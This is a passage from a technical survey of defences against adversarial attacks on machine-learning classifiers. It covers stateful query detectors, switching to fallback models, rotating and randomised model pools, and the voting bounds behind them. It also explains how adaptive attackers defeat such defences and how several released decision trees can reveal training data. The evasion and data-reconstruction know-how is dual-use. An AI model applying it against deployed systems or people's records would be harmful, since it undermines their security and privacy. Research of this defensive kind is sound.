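Innocent queries can also be similar, which makes detection difficult. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that comparing queries one pair at a time leads to false alarms, and that an attacker can adjust the size of each change to stay just below the similarity threshold. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors and shows how that rate trades off against false alarms.

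In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) reduced false alarms by adding a second test. Their system first collects similar queries, then examines the probability that the model assigned to one class across the sequence. This probability tends to follow a trend during an attack, because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, but it should vary without a trend in a series of similar camera images.

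They compared their system with Blacklight, an earlier stateful detector, on 100 sequences of each kind. Each cell gives the number of sequences flagged for CIFAR-10, then for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Detector | Attacks | Noisy copies of one image | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 100, 100 | 97, 76 | 100, 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 53, 41 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
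| Lee and colleagues | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The perfect scores are probably optimistic, since Lee and colleagues also used camera stills to set their thresholds. A steady change in a real scene, such as a car approaching the camera, might also produce a trend. But Lee and colleagues' system usually identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, whereas the attacks they studied can need 20,000 or more to succeed. A defender can therefore respond before the first wrong decision. Blocking the account may be enough, and it affects fewer people than replacing the model.

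The approach also works outside image recognition. *MalProtect* (2023) applied it to malware classifiers. On a dataset of Android apps, attackers evaded earlier stateful defences more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time.

However, stateful detectors offer little protection against an attacker who builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits each one once. They would also miss many dishonest loan applicants who each apply once, perhaps after reading the same advice online.

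### How much the defender must know about the attack

Hsu and colleagues write that reactive robustness "does not require identifying the attack", only enough diversity in the Rashomon set. This is true of how the defense works, since a fallback model that ignores income resists lies about income whether or not the lender knows about them.

The defender needs evidence of an attack to know when to switch, and evidence of what kind of attack it is to choose a good replacement. Hsu and colleagues accept part of this when they say that diversity must align with the attack, and their results for the best model in the pool relied on correct labels for the attacked inputs. A lender that knows only that its losses have risen can switch, but it may choose a model with the same weakness.

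A sample of altered inputs with correct labels is enough evidence to compare fallback models, even if nobody can explain why the deployed model failed on them.

### The cost of a late switch

If the lender takes three days to detect the attack, the number of wrong decisions is

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 × 3 = 480.

Switching models does not undo the wrong decisions made before the switch. Their number grows in proportion to the delay, so a lender that waited six months for borrowers to default would make about 29,000 of them. Choosing the replacement also takes time, and each day spent collecting labels adds another 160 wrong decisions unless staff review suspicious applications in the meantime.

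The lender can use the fallback to find some of the past errors. If it runs the fallback on all 30,000 applications from those three days, and the models disagree at the rates given above, it will find about 3,290 disagreements, of which about 336 will be successful attacks. Staff would review roughly ten cases for each attack they found, and they would miss the other 144 attacks. They could shorten the list by reviewing only loans that the deployed model approved and the fallback would reject. The lender may no longer be able to cancel those loans.

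### Choosing a fallback without labels

When no attacked inputs are available, the simplest rule is to choose the stored model that disagrees most with the deployed one on clean data. The tree experiments by Hsu and colleagues support this rule on four of six datasets, but it is a weaker guide on the other two, Adult and Bank. An attacker cannot predict a random choice, but its expected accuracy is only the average of the stored models, which may be poor. A reasonable compromise is to choose at random among the models that disagree more with the deployed one.

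If the defender has unlabelled inputs that are almost certainly successful attacks, disagreement on those inputs is a better guide. A detector usually flags too many other inputs for its output to be used this way. In the earlier example, only about 62 of the 554 flagged inputs were successful attacks, so disagreement on the flagged inputs would mostly reflect disagreement on ordinary applicants.

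The defender can also attack the deployed model. To do this, the defender takes past cases with known outcomes, alters the inputs as an attacker might, and scores every fallback on the altered cases. The known outcomes still serve as labels, provided the changes are too small to alter the correct answer. The defender can do this for several plausible attacks before any real one occurs, and store a ranking of fallbacks for each. But these rankings are useful only if one of the simulated attacks resembles the real one, so the defender has to identify the real attack at least roughly.

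### Choosing a fallback with labels

A labelled sample of real attacked inputs is the best evidence, and one sample can score every model in the pool. The question is how large it must be. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. For one model and n independent, randomly chosen inputs, the probability that the measured accuracy is wrong by more than t is at most

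2e^(−2nt²).

With M models, the probability that at least one estimate is wrong by more than t is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a step known as a union bound. Setting this sum to 5% gives

t = √(ln(40M) / 2n).

For 100 fallback models, 200 labels give t ≈ 0.14, so with 95% confidence every estimate is within about 14 percentage points of its true value. With 1,000 labels, the margin is about 6 points. The model with the highest score may be overestimated while the best model is underestimated, so the chosen model could be worse than the best by up to twice the margin, which is about 29 points with 200 labels and 13 points with 1,000.

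These are worst-case limits, and the actual loss will usually be much smaller. With 200 labels, a defender can reliably choose a fallback with 70% accuracy over one with 30%, but cannot reliably rank models a few points apart. Adding labels helps much more than testing fewer models. Testing ten models instead of 100 only reduces the margin from 14 to 12 points.

Finding 200 attacked inputs may be harder than labelling them. If successful attacks make up 11% of a detector's alarms, staff must examine about 1,800 alarms to find that many, which is more than three days' worth of alarms in the example. The sample would also contain only attacks that the detector can catch, and the fallback that works best against them may not be the best against the attacks it misses.

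Accuracy on attacked inputs should not be the only criterion, since 98% of the lender's applications are ordinary. Suppose a fallback raises accuracy on the 200 attacked applications from 20% to 70%, which prevents 100 errors a day. If it is one percentage point less accurate on the 9,800 ordinary applications, it adds 98 errors and cancels nearly the whole gain. At three points, it adds 294. In general, switching reduces the number of errors only if

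a × (gain on attacked inputs) > (1 − a) × (loss on ordinary inputs),

where a is the attacked share. A tolerance of 1–3% therefore sounds small but can be too large when attacks are rare. The lender might still switch if successful attacks cost more than ordinary errors, or if it expects the attack to spread. Otherwise, keeping the deployed model and sending suspicious applications to staff may be better.

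### Changed decisions and new weaknesses

Switching models can affect ordinary users even when both models are equally accurate. If the models disagree on 10% of the 9,800 ordinary applications, switching changes 980 decisions a day. Because the models are equally accurate, half of these changes correct an error and half introduce one. So 490 honest applicants a day, three times the number of successful attacks, get a wrong decision that the old model would have got right.

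Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that this arbitrariness conflicts with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as overall, and requires the systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers measure how much equally good models disagree about each individual and share the results with the organisations that use the system. During a switch, a lender could use these results to send people with conflicting predictions to a human reviewer, so that the outcome doesn't depend on when they applied.

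A switch can also make some inputs easier to attack. In the example, the fallback might correct 112 of the 160 successful attacks but fail on 12 of the 40 altered applications that the old model handled correctly. Reporting only the net gain of 100 would leave out these 12 new errors.

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues counted a "robustness negative flip" when they could find a successful attack on an input against the new model but not against the old one. They crafted new attacks for each model, so the measure shows what an attacker could do after adapting to the switch.

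They compared seven image classifiers designed to resist attacks, using CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Moving to a more robust model still made 2.5% to 6.3% of test images newly vulnerable. The most relevant comparison for a pool is between two almost equally robust models, with successful attacks on 44.15% and 44.05% of images. Switching from the first to the second exposed 6.2% of images that had been safe, and switching back exposed 6.65%.

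Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training, fine-tunes the new model on adversarial examples and penalizes it for departing from the old model's outputs, but only on training inputs where the old model resisted attack. The new model can still differ where the old one failed, which is where a fallback needs to differ. In their experiments, this reduced regressions in both accuracy and robustness better than competing methods. But it requires training, so a defender would have to apply it to the fallbacks before an attack. A fallback trained to match one deployed model might also regress when it replaces another.

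### A procedure for switching

A defender can combine these checks as follows:

1. **Prepare.** Record each stored model's clean accuracy, its errors by class, its disagreement with the deployed model and its results under simulated attacks. Set the alarm thresholds and the conditions for reversing a switch. Prepare a detector for each fallback.
2. **Confirm the alarm.** Save the suspicious inputs and label a sample. Check for harmless causes, such as a data-processing fault or a new group of customers. Block abusive accounts and send high-risk cases to staff while this is going on.
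3. **Remove outdated fallbacks.** Score the pool on recent ordinary cases and exclude models that have become too inaccurate.
4. **Choose.** Rank the remaining models on labelled attacked inputs. If there are none, use the closest simulated attack, or failing that, choose among the models most distant from the deployed one. Check that the expected gain exceeds the loss on ordinary inputs.
5. **Test.** Run the chosen model alongside the deployed one without acting on its predictions. Use labelled inputs that played no part in the choice, because the winner's score is likely to be too high. Count the ordinary decisions that would change and the attacked inputs that would become new errors.
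6. **Switch in stages.** Give the fallback a small share of the decisions first, then increase it if the results match the test. If the attack is causing severe harm, switch fully at once and have staff check more of the decisions.
7. **Roll back if necessary.** Keep the old model ready to run. Restore it if the alarm was false or if the fallback breaches the agreed limits on ordinary cases. If the attack is still going on, restoring the old model reopens the original weakness, so use another tested fallback or human review instead.
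8. **Correct past decisions.** Run the fallback on cases decided since the attack began, and review those where it disagrees with the old model. Add the confirmed attacks to the test set for the next switch.

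## Rotating models, and attackers who target the whole pool

A defender who waits for an alarm before switching models has to accept the wrong decisions made in the meantime. The defender can instead act in advance by replacing models on a schedule, drawing one at random for each query, or letting several vote. These schemes can stop some attacks on the first attempt, but they are much weaker against an attacker who has prepared for every model in the pool.

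### A pool that expires

Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, described a moving target defence for image classifiers. It starts from one accurate network, the base model, and builds a pool of ten copies:

1. Disturb the weights. The defender adds random noise to the base model's weights, separately for each copy. More noise makes the copies more different but less accurate.
2. Retrain on transformed data. Each copy trains on its own version of the training images, for example rotated or shifted ones. If its accuracy does not recover to within a set margin of the base model's, the defender starts again with less noise.
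3. Adversarially train some of the copies. This applied to five of the ten for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and to eight or nine for CIFAR-10. The rest stay undefended because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.
4. Route each query. A detector measures how far the input lies from the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the most confident adversarially trained copy answers. Otherwise the most confident undefended copy does.
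5. Replace the pool. After a fixed number of queries (1,000 in the experiments), a new pool takes over, which the defender has trained in advance.

Training time limits how often the last step can happen. Suppose a new pool takes ten hours to train, each answer takes 0.1 seconds, queries arrive without a break, and one spare pool is ready. The query limit must then be at least about 360,000, or the spare will expire before its replacement is trained. With ten spare pools, the limit could fall to 36,000.

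The table compares the accuracy of Morphence-2.0, at the stricter of its two detector thresholds, with that of a single adversarially trained model. The C&W (Carlini–Wagner) attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a model misclassify it, and the SPSA attack uses only the model's outputs for the inputs it submits.

| Attack | MNIST, single model | MNIST, Morphence-2.0 | CIFAR-10, single model | CIFAR-10, Morphence-2.0 |
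|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.6% | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | 42.4% | 86.5% | 36.6% | 46.8% |
| PGD | 4.1% | 94.1% | 14.5% | 52.0% |
| C&W | 0.0% | 96.4% | 1.3% | 44.7% |
| SPSA | 59.4% | 98.6% | 59.1% | 75.1% |

These gains are weak evidence of how the pool would perform against an attacker who knows it. For FGSM, PGD and C&W, Amich and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the base model only, so the results show how well attacks on the base model transfer to its copies. The C&W attack reduced the single model's accuracy to 0% on MNIST. Its minimal changes seldom transfer between models, so the attacker probably had direct access to the single model but not to the pool, which would make the comparison uneven.

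The large attack budget is another reason for doubt. All the attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255. In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), the best of the strong adversarially trained models tested on CIFAR-10 kept about 71% accuracy at 8/255. Morphence-2.0 seems unlikely to have kept 52% accuracy at a far larger budget if the attacker had targeted the pool itself.

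Only the SPSA attack queried the pool. To test whether replacing the pool helps, Amich and colleagues built SPSA examples against the first pool and submitted them to the next four. Of the examples that had fooled the first pool, about 87% failed against the later ones on MNIST, but only about 21% failed on CIFAR-10.

The copies probably share too many weaknesses because they all start from one base model. In a test on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, 95% of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy also fooled another when all copies were retrained on the same images. Retraining them on differently transformed images only reduced this to 86%. Adversarially training some of the copies reduced transfer further, but training all of them increased it again because the copies became more alike.

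Between replacements, the routing step always sends a given input to the same copy, so an attacker with full knowledge could treat the whole pool as one fixed classifier. The defence also depends on its detector. At the looser threshold, the detector sent only 44% of PGD images from CIFAR-10 to the adversarially trained copies, and accuracy against PGD fell from 52.0% to 28.2%. Amich and colleagues did not test attacks meant to deceive the detector.

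Another moving-target defence, MTD-AD (2025), protects network intrusion detectors by randomly shifting the boundary between normal and suspicious traffic. Adversarial examples tend to lie close to that boundary, so a small shift can put them back on the correct side. An attacker who can make larger changes to the traffic can respond by pushing the examples further past the boundary.

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan et al., 2022) introduces Neo, which replaces a model after an attacker has stolen it. The defender trains each new version with extra artificial data so that its decision boundaries differ slightly from the stolen version's. A filter then flags inputs that fit the stolen version suspiciously well. In tests, Neo recovered from seven to ten successive thefts, and from slightly fewer when the attacker knew how it worked. Neo and reactive robustness both respond to a known event, but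 Neo relies on specially trained versions and a filter, whereas a Rashomon set supplies models that already exist.

### Drawing a model at random

A defender can keep the same pool and draw a different model from it for each query. The attacker may know every model but cannot know which one will answer. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) uses game theory to decide how often to draw each model. In its setup, called a Stackelberg game, the defender first fixes the probabilities, and the attacker then learns them and chooses the most damaging attack.

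The experiment used three networks of different types, trained on MNIST, and one FGSM attack built against each. The first three rows of the table give each network's accuracy under each attack, and the last two rows are derived from those accuracies.

| Model that answers | Attack on convolutional | Attack on perceptron | Attack on recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 11.6% | 47.5% | 74.7% |
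| Multilayer perceptron | 36.4% | 2.0% | 38.1% |
| Recurrent network | 35.7% | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Random, equal probabilities | 27.9% | 24.5% | 40.8% |
| Random, best probabilities | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

The best single network has a worst-case accuracy of 11.6%. Choosing among the three networks with equal probability raises this to 24.5%, which is the accuracy under the attack on the perceptron, the attacker's best option. The best mix uses the recurrent network for 66.5% of queries, the convolutional network for 27.4% and the perceptron for 6.1%. All three attacks then do equal damage, so knowing the probabilities does not help the attacker.

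The same method did better on ImageNet. Sengupta and colleagues tested six well-known networks against attacks that add one fixed pattern to every image. The best mix classified 42% of attacked images correctly, while no single network exceeded about 22% against its worst attack.

Choosing among models with equal probability can be worse than using one model. After adversarial training, the convolutional network's highest error rate was 20%, against a C&W attack. Drawing the three networks equally often gives an error of about 23%, because the recurrent network was wrong on 40% of those images. The published accuracy figures imply that the best mix would use the convolutional network for 60% of queries and the perceptron for 40%, with an error of 16%. Sengupta and colleagues report about 24% for their optimised method, which is much closer to the error for equal probabilities than to 16%.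 The C&W results come from only 20 images.

The guarantee covers only the attacks listed in the game, each of which targeted a single network. If one change could fool all three networks, no choice of probabilities would help.

### Random selection compared with voting

When the defender picks a model at random for each input, the error rate is proportional to the number of models the attack fools. A majority vote fails only when the attack fools most of them. In a pool of three, an attacker who can fool any one model on every input causes errors on a third of inputs under random selection and on none under voting. If the attacker can fool two, errors rise to two-thirds of inputs under random selection and to all inputs under voting.

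Random selection has another weakness if the attacker can retry the same example. An example that fools one model in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A fixed group of models that votes gives the same answer every time the example is repeated.

*HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods. For each input, the system draws four of ten networks and takes a majority vote, breaking ties at random. The attacker knows the pool and builds each adversarial example against four of the networks. The table gives accuracy under some of the attacks, including BIM, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient, and JSMA, which alters the few features that matter most.

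| Task and attack | One fixed network | One random network | Vote of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions, BIM | 18.4% | 54.7% | 99.3% |
| Handwritten digits, JSMA | 0.3% | 74.6% | 94.9% |
| Heartbeats, C&W | 52.1% | 50.5% | 68.2% |
| Sentiment of tweets, BIM | 15.2% | 20.4% | 21.0% |

Voting helped on three of these tasks but hardly at all on tweets, where clean accuracy was 66%. Tahayori and colleagues explain that, on tweets, attacks aimed at particular networks often fooled most of the others too.

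The reported failure rate for network intrusions, 0.7%, is too low for the design described. If a randomly drawn network is wrong 45% of the time, then on average 4.5 of the ten networks are wrong about each input. A vote of four randomly drawn networks would fail on at least 15% of inputs, even if the fooled networks never agreed on a wrong label. The two tests therefore probably differed in more than the use of voting.

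The attacker in this experiment targeted only four of the ten networks, which favours voting. Suppose an attack always fools its targets, they all give the same wrong label, and the other networks are always right. With four targets, the vote fails on 33% of inputs and a randomly drawn network fails on 40%. With seven targets, the vote fails on 82% and a randomly drawn network on 70%.

Hsu and colleagues prove two limits on how often a vote fails. Theorem C.6 assumes that an attack fools each of k models with probability at most p, where p is below one half and k is odd, and that the models fail independently. The majority is then wrong with probability at most

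(2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ.

The base is less than 1, so the limit falls exponentially as the defender adds models. At p = 0.3, the limit is 38% for 11 models and about 0.015% for 101. The true failure rate for 11 independent models is only about 8%.

Models that learned from the same data are unlikely to fail independently. Theorem C.7 therefore allows the errors of any two models to have a correlation of up to ρ (rho), and gives the limit

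p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / ( p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] + k(½ − p)² ).

At p = 0.3, the two theorems give these limits on how often the vote fails:

| Models | Independent errors (C.6) | Correlation up to 0.1 (C.7) | Correlation up to 0.5 (C.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 38% | 49% | 74% |
| 101 | 0.015% | 36% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 34% | 72% |

When the models' errors are correlated, adding models soon stops improving the guarantee. At p = 0.3, a vote is certain to beat a single model only if the correlation is below about 0.08, however many models vote. These are worst-case limits, and a real vote may do much better. The expected error of a randomly drawn model is the average of the models' error rates, regardless of correlation.

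Both theorems assume that the attack fools each model on fewer than half of the inputs. This is plausible when an attack built against one model is transferred to the others, but not when the attack targets the whole pool. Hsu and colleagues attacked near-optimal trees directly and found nearly all of them fragile. An attack that fooled every voting model at once would also defeat the vote.

### Whether randomness helps in theory

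Theorists disagreed for some time about whether random selection offers anything that a fixed classifier cannot. *Randomization Matters* (Pinot et al., 2020) proved that under mild conditions on the data, some random mixture outperforms any given deterministic classifier. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia et al., 2023) proved that for any random classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. The results are compatible because the first assumes an attacker who is penalized for making changes, while the second assumes one who can make any change within the budget without penalty.

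The second result has a short proof for a pool of k models drawn with equal probability. Consider k fixed rules, where rule j approves a loan if at least j models predict repayment. Suppose the attacker can make at most m models wrong at once about a particular applicant.

- Under random selection, the probability of an error is m/k.
- If the applicant would default, the attacker can get m models to predict repayment, which defeats rules 1 to m.
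- If the applicant would repay, the attacker can leave only k − m models predicting repayment, which defeats the m rules that require more than that.

Either way, exactly m of the k rules fail, so their average error equals that of random selection. So at least one rule does at least as well as random selection over the whole set of applicants.

That rule is not always the majority vote, and finding it requires an estimate of how many models an attacker can fool. Random selection can still beat every individual model in the pool, as it did in MTDeep. Its main advantage over a well-chosen vote is that it needs less computation, because it runs only one model on each input instead of all of them.

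### The cost of fooling every model

The norm and the angles between the models affect how much larger a change must be to fool the whole pool rather than one model. The linear setting that Hsu and colleagues use for Theorem 5.1 is enough to calculate the difference. In one example, k linear models have weight vectors w₁ to wₖ of length 1, all at right angles to each other. All k models classify an input correctly, and the input lies at distance d from each decision boundary.

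To reach all the boundaries, the change δ must move the input by at least d along each of the k weight vectors, towards the wrong side. Since the vectors are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖δ‖₂ ≥ √(d² + d² + … + d²) = d√k.

The attacker can achieve this minimum by moving exactly d along each vector. Fooling ten orthogonal models together therefore takes an L2 perturbation about 3.2 times as large as fooling one, and fooling 100 takes one ten times as large. The required size grows more slowly than the number of models because a single perturbation can work on all of them at once.

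Under an L∞ budget, fooling the whole pool may require no larger a change to any single feature than fooling one model. If each model uses a separate set of features, the attacker can alter each set by the amount that would fool its model. Under an L0 budget, the number of altered features grows in proportion to the number of models, k, because the attacker must alter features in all k sets. A pool of models with separate features is therefore better suited to settings where each feature is hard to falsify, such as a loan application where an attacker would have to forge documents, than to settings where the attacker can slightly alter every feature.

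Models that share some direction are cheaper to fool together. If every pair of weight vectors has the same positive cosine c, the minimum L2 change is

d √( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) ).

The table gives this cost as a multiple of the cost of fooling one model.

| Models | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.29 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.03 | 1.41 |

For any positive c, the multiple never exceeds 1/√c, however many models the defender adds. The attacker can sometimes use an even smaller perturbation by moving along the direction between the class averages, which every accurate linear and quadratic model of handwritten digits used. If every model has a cosine of 0.9 with that direction, the perturbation along it that fools them all is only 11% larger than the one needed to fool a single model.

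A pool may be no stronger than one good model against an attacker who prepares for the whole pool. Suppose again that k redundant features are all +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. Each person is at distance 1 from the boundary of a model that uses one feature, so fooling all k single-feature models requires a change of size √k. Each person is also at distance √k from the boundary of a single model that weights all k features equally, so the k separate models are exactly as strong as that one model against this attacker.

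Random selection and voting are weaker than this. To defeat a majority vote of 11 orthogonal models, the attacker needs to fool only six, which takes a perturbation about 2.4 times as large as fooling one, compared with 3.3 times for fooling all 11. With a perturbation of the same size, random selection would fail on 55% of such inputs. The pool's advantage over a single model that uses every feature is that an attacker who knows only the deployed model has to start again after each switch.

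### Joint attacks on decision trees

Hsu and colleagues expect attackers to have difficulty targeting several near-optimal trees at once, because the attack takes a lot of computation and a change that fools every tree may not exist. They tested this on their six tabular datasets, building each Rashomon set from a sample of only 100 rows. They selected up to ten trees, adding one at a time by the farthest rule. After each addition, they searched all combinations of the trees' decision regions for altered inputs that fooled all the chosen trees at once.

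Hsu and colleagues compared this joint attack with an attack on the best tree alone. Attacking only the best tree did more damage to that tree but less to the chosen trees overall. As they added trees, the joint attack weakened, and accuracy rose for the best tree, the worst tree and the average. They conclude that when the set is diverse, the attacker must choose between a strong attack that transfers poorly and a weaker one that works on many trees.

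The result supports the idea that diversity limits joint attacks, but the test was small and the attacker's goal was demanding. Trees fitted to 100 rows may differ more than trees fitted to tens of thousands of rows, because a small sample leaves more doubt about which features matter. The selection rule also favoured dissimilar trees. Joint attacks would probably work better against a more ordinary pool.

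An attacker rarely needs to fool every tree. An input that fools nine trees out of ten succeeds 90% of the time if the defender picks a tree at random, and always succeeds if the trees vote. A search that accepts only inputs that fool all ten would reject that input. Accuracy could therefore rise as trees are added partly because the attack's goal becomes stricter. A more informative test would have the attacker maximise the number of fooled trees.

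The amount of computation required may not protect the pool either. The exhaustive search takes exponential time, which is why Hsu and colleagues stopped at ten trees, and they know of no efficient method. But researchers already have practical attacks on large tree ensembles, and adapting them to cause errors in several separate trees at once may not be much harder. Shallow trees are small enough for a person to read, so an attacker who obtains them may not need much computation.

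### The record under adaptive attackers

Researchers have often found that defences built on diversity or randomness fail once someone designs an attack for them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al., 2017) studied three defences that each combined several weaker components. An attacker who took all the components into account defeated all three defences with small changes to the input. The components' weaknesses differed but overlapped enough for the attacker to exploit them together.

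In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences from leading conferences. Most of the original papers included tests against adaptive attackers, but the tests were not thorough enough. One defence was ADP, which trains networks to differ from one another. Others combined networks of different numerical precision or relied on random changes to the input.

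Earlier work had reported that choosing among networks at random was considerably more robust than using a single adversarially trained one. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved that the usual test, which averages the models' gradients, can fail badly. If two models are vulnerable to changes in opposite directions, the average may not give a useful direction for an attack, although a change aimed at either model would succeed half the time. Using an attack that avoids this problem, Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than standard adversarially trained models.

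Their result is especially concerning for pools with a few weak members. Random selection is bound to pick a weak model some of the time, and the attacker can then succeed easily, as happened with the recurrent network in MTDeep.

A later defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combined predictions from several layers of one network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions obscured the gradients that standard attacks rely on. Their adapted attack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, reduced the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

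Diversity can also help the attacker. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yao and colleagues that attacks transfer better when the attacker builds them on a more diverse set of substitute models. An attacker who can train a varied pool may therefore find changes to an input that fool many of the defender's models, even without access to them. *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI* (Martin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) combined diverse networks with random input transformations, but according to Tahayori and colleagues, an attacker with good substitute models could still get past that defence.

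Recent work has made strong tests faster. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked an adversarially trained model on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The model's measured accuracy was 37.4% under a standard quick attack, but only 31.3% under a slower one that took about 55 minutes. Their new attack measured 31.4% in 11 minutes. They tested a single fixed model, which is the easiest case. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the gap between weak and strong tests can be much larger for a random pool.

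Rotation may still work. Most of the failures involved image networks, and nobody seems to have published a comparable large-scale test of shallow trees that use different features. But the failures do mean that results from attacks on one model, or on a fixed subset of the pool, are best-case estimates. A convincing test would give the attacker every stored model, the selection probabilities and the voting rule, and would hide only the random draw. It would also compare the pool with its own best member. Hsu and colleagues do not claim that diversity guarantees robustness against all adaptive attacks.

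### What secrecy adds and how queries erode it

The schemes depend on secrecy to different degrees. MTDeep assumes that the attacker knows the networks and the probabilities of choosing them, so only the choice made each time has to stay secret. Switching after detection depends on keeping the fallback models secret, because an attacker who knows them can prepare for them before the first attack.

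Keeping the weights secret may not be enough to protect the pool. Amich and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows exactly how Morphence-2.0 works still cannot rebuild the same pool, because the attacker cannot reproduce its random noise. But the attacker can build a similar pool by the same method, and does not need the exact weights if 86% of successful adversarial examples transfer from one copy to another.

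Near-optimal trees are even harder to keep secret if the attacker has similar data. Changing a few rows of a dataset barely alters its Rashomon set, so an attacker with almost the same data can compute almost the same set. The defender can then hide only which of perhaps a million trees are in the pool and which one is in use.

Queries can reveal that too. Each yes-or-no answer can rule out up to half of the candidate trees, so about 20 well-chosen queries could in principle identify one tree among a million, though they could not distinguish it from trees that make the same predictions. Real attackers would usually need more, since their data would not match exactly and they could not always find inputs that split the candidates evenly. Even so, a limit of 1,000 queries per pool would allow them many more than they need.

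Random selection slows this process by mixing answers from different models, but does not prevent it. An attacker who can submit the same input 400 times can use the share of each answer to estimate the combined probability of selecting the models that give it, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. Amich and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who guesses the size of their pool could work out which model answers which query by watching for patterns. They replace the pool for this reason, and prefer doing so to refusing suspicious users, which could shut out legitimate ones.

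Stored fallbacks have an advantage over rotating models here because they cannot leak anything through their answers until they are used, whereas rotation continually exposes every model in the pool. A defender could combine the two by rotating a few models in normal use and keeping others, trained on different data or features, in reserve until an attack succeeds.

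## How many models together reveal training data

An attacker who obtains several models from a pool can use them to learn about the people in the training data. Models that rely on different features make good fallbacks, but because their features differ, each can reveal something that the others do not.

Suppose a lender trains two tiny decision trees on the same four past borrowers and publishes both. Each leaf shows how many training rows of each class ended there, as is common in tree software.

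- Tree A asks about missed payments. Both defaulters had missed one, and neither of the two people who repaid had.
- Tree B asks about permanent jobs. Both people who repaid had one, and so did one of the defaulters.

An attacker who has both trees can write out all four records, though without names. A second tree about missed payments would have given the attacker no information beyond tree A.

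### How much one small tree can reveal

Hsu and colleagues measure leakage by mutual information, written I(f; S), which is the amount by which seeing a model f reduces uncertainty about its training data S. Their Theorem 4.1 covers a tree with ℓ leaves, trained on data with d yes-or-no features and two classes:

I(f; S) = O(ℓ log d).

The information a tree carries is at most a constant times the number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features. The proof relies on counting the possible trees, since a tree cannot carry more information than it takes to pick it out from all the others. With 8 leaves and 20 features, the count in the proof is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ trees, so one tree carries at most 54 bits. Doubling the leaves raises the limit to 119 bits, while doubling the features raises it only to 61.

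A table of 100 people with 20 features and a label contains up to 2,100 bits, so one such tree can reveal only a small part of it. But the limits for separate trees add up to 2,160 bits for 40 trees, at which point the theorem no longer rules out recovering the whole table. Real trees overlap in what they reveal, so they usually reveal less than this total.

The theorem also counts only the information in a tree's questions and predictions. The numbers of rows in the leaves could add another 61 bits for 100 people and 8 leaves. A sparse tree published with these counts is therefore less private than the theorem implies.

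### What averaging more models reveals

Theorem 5.6 concerns an attacker who averages the predictions of m models drawn at random from a Rashomon set of N. For people with features x, let p be the probability of label 1 according to the training data, μ the average prediction of all N models, and σ² the variance of their predictions. The expected gap between p and the attacker's average is at most

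√( (p − μ)² + (N − m)σ² / ((N − 1)m) ).

The first term is the error that all the models make on average, and it doesn't depend on how many models the attacker sees. The second is the error from seeing only a sample of the models, and it shrinks to zero as m approaches N. Suppose p is 0.7 and 60% of 1,000 models predict label 1, so that μ is 0.6 and σ² is 0.24. The limit is then 0.50 for one model, 0.18 for ten, 0.11 for 100 and 0.10 for all 1,000.

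Hsu and colleagues checked this on five artificial distributions with four yes-or-no features. The average of the trees approached the true probabilities as they added more trees.

If all the models agreed, σ² would be zero and the first model would reveal as much as the whole set. The theorem therefore shows that releasing further models reveals more when the models differ, but not that a varied set always reveals more in total. The theorem also covers only how labels depend on features, which any good classifier should learn. A competitor could use this to estimate default rates for each type of customer without learning who the customers were.

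Theorem C.5 bounds how much a new model can help an attacker who combines the released models in the best possible weighted average. The new model can bring that average closer to the truth by at most its distance, averaged over inputs, from the nearest weighted average of the old models. Diversity alone does not guarantee a gain, since a model with random predictions would differ from the others and reveal nothing.

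### Reconstructing the training rows

Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, introduced an attack called DRAFT that recovers individual rows. The attacker needs each tree's questions and the counts in its leaves. DRAFT turns the example of the four borrowers into a general method:

1. Set up a table with the right number of blank rows.
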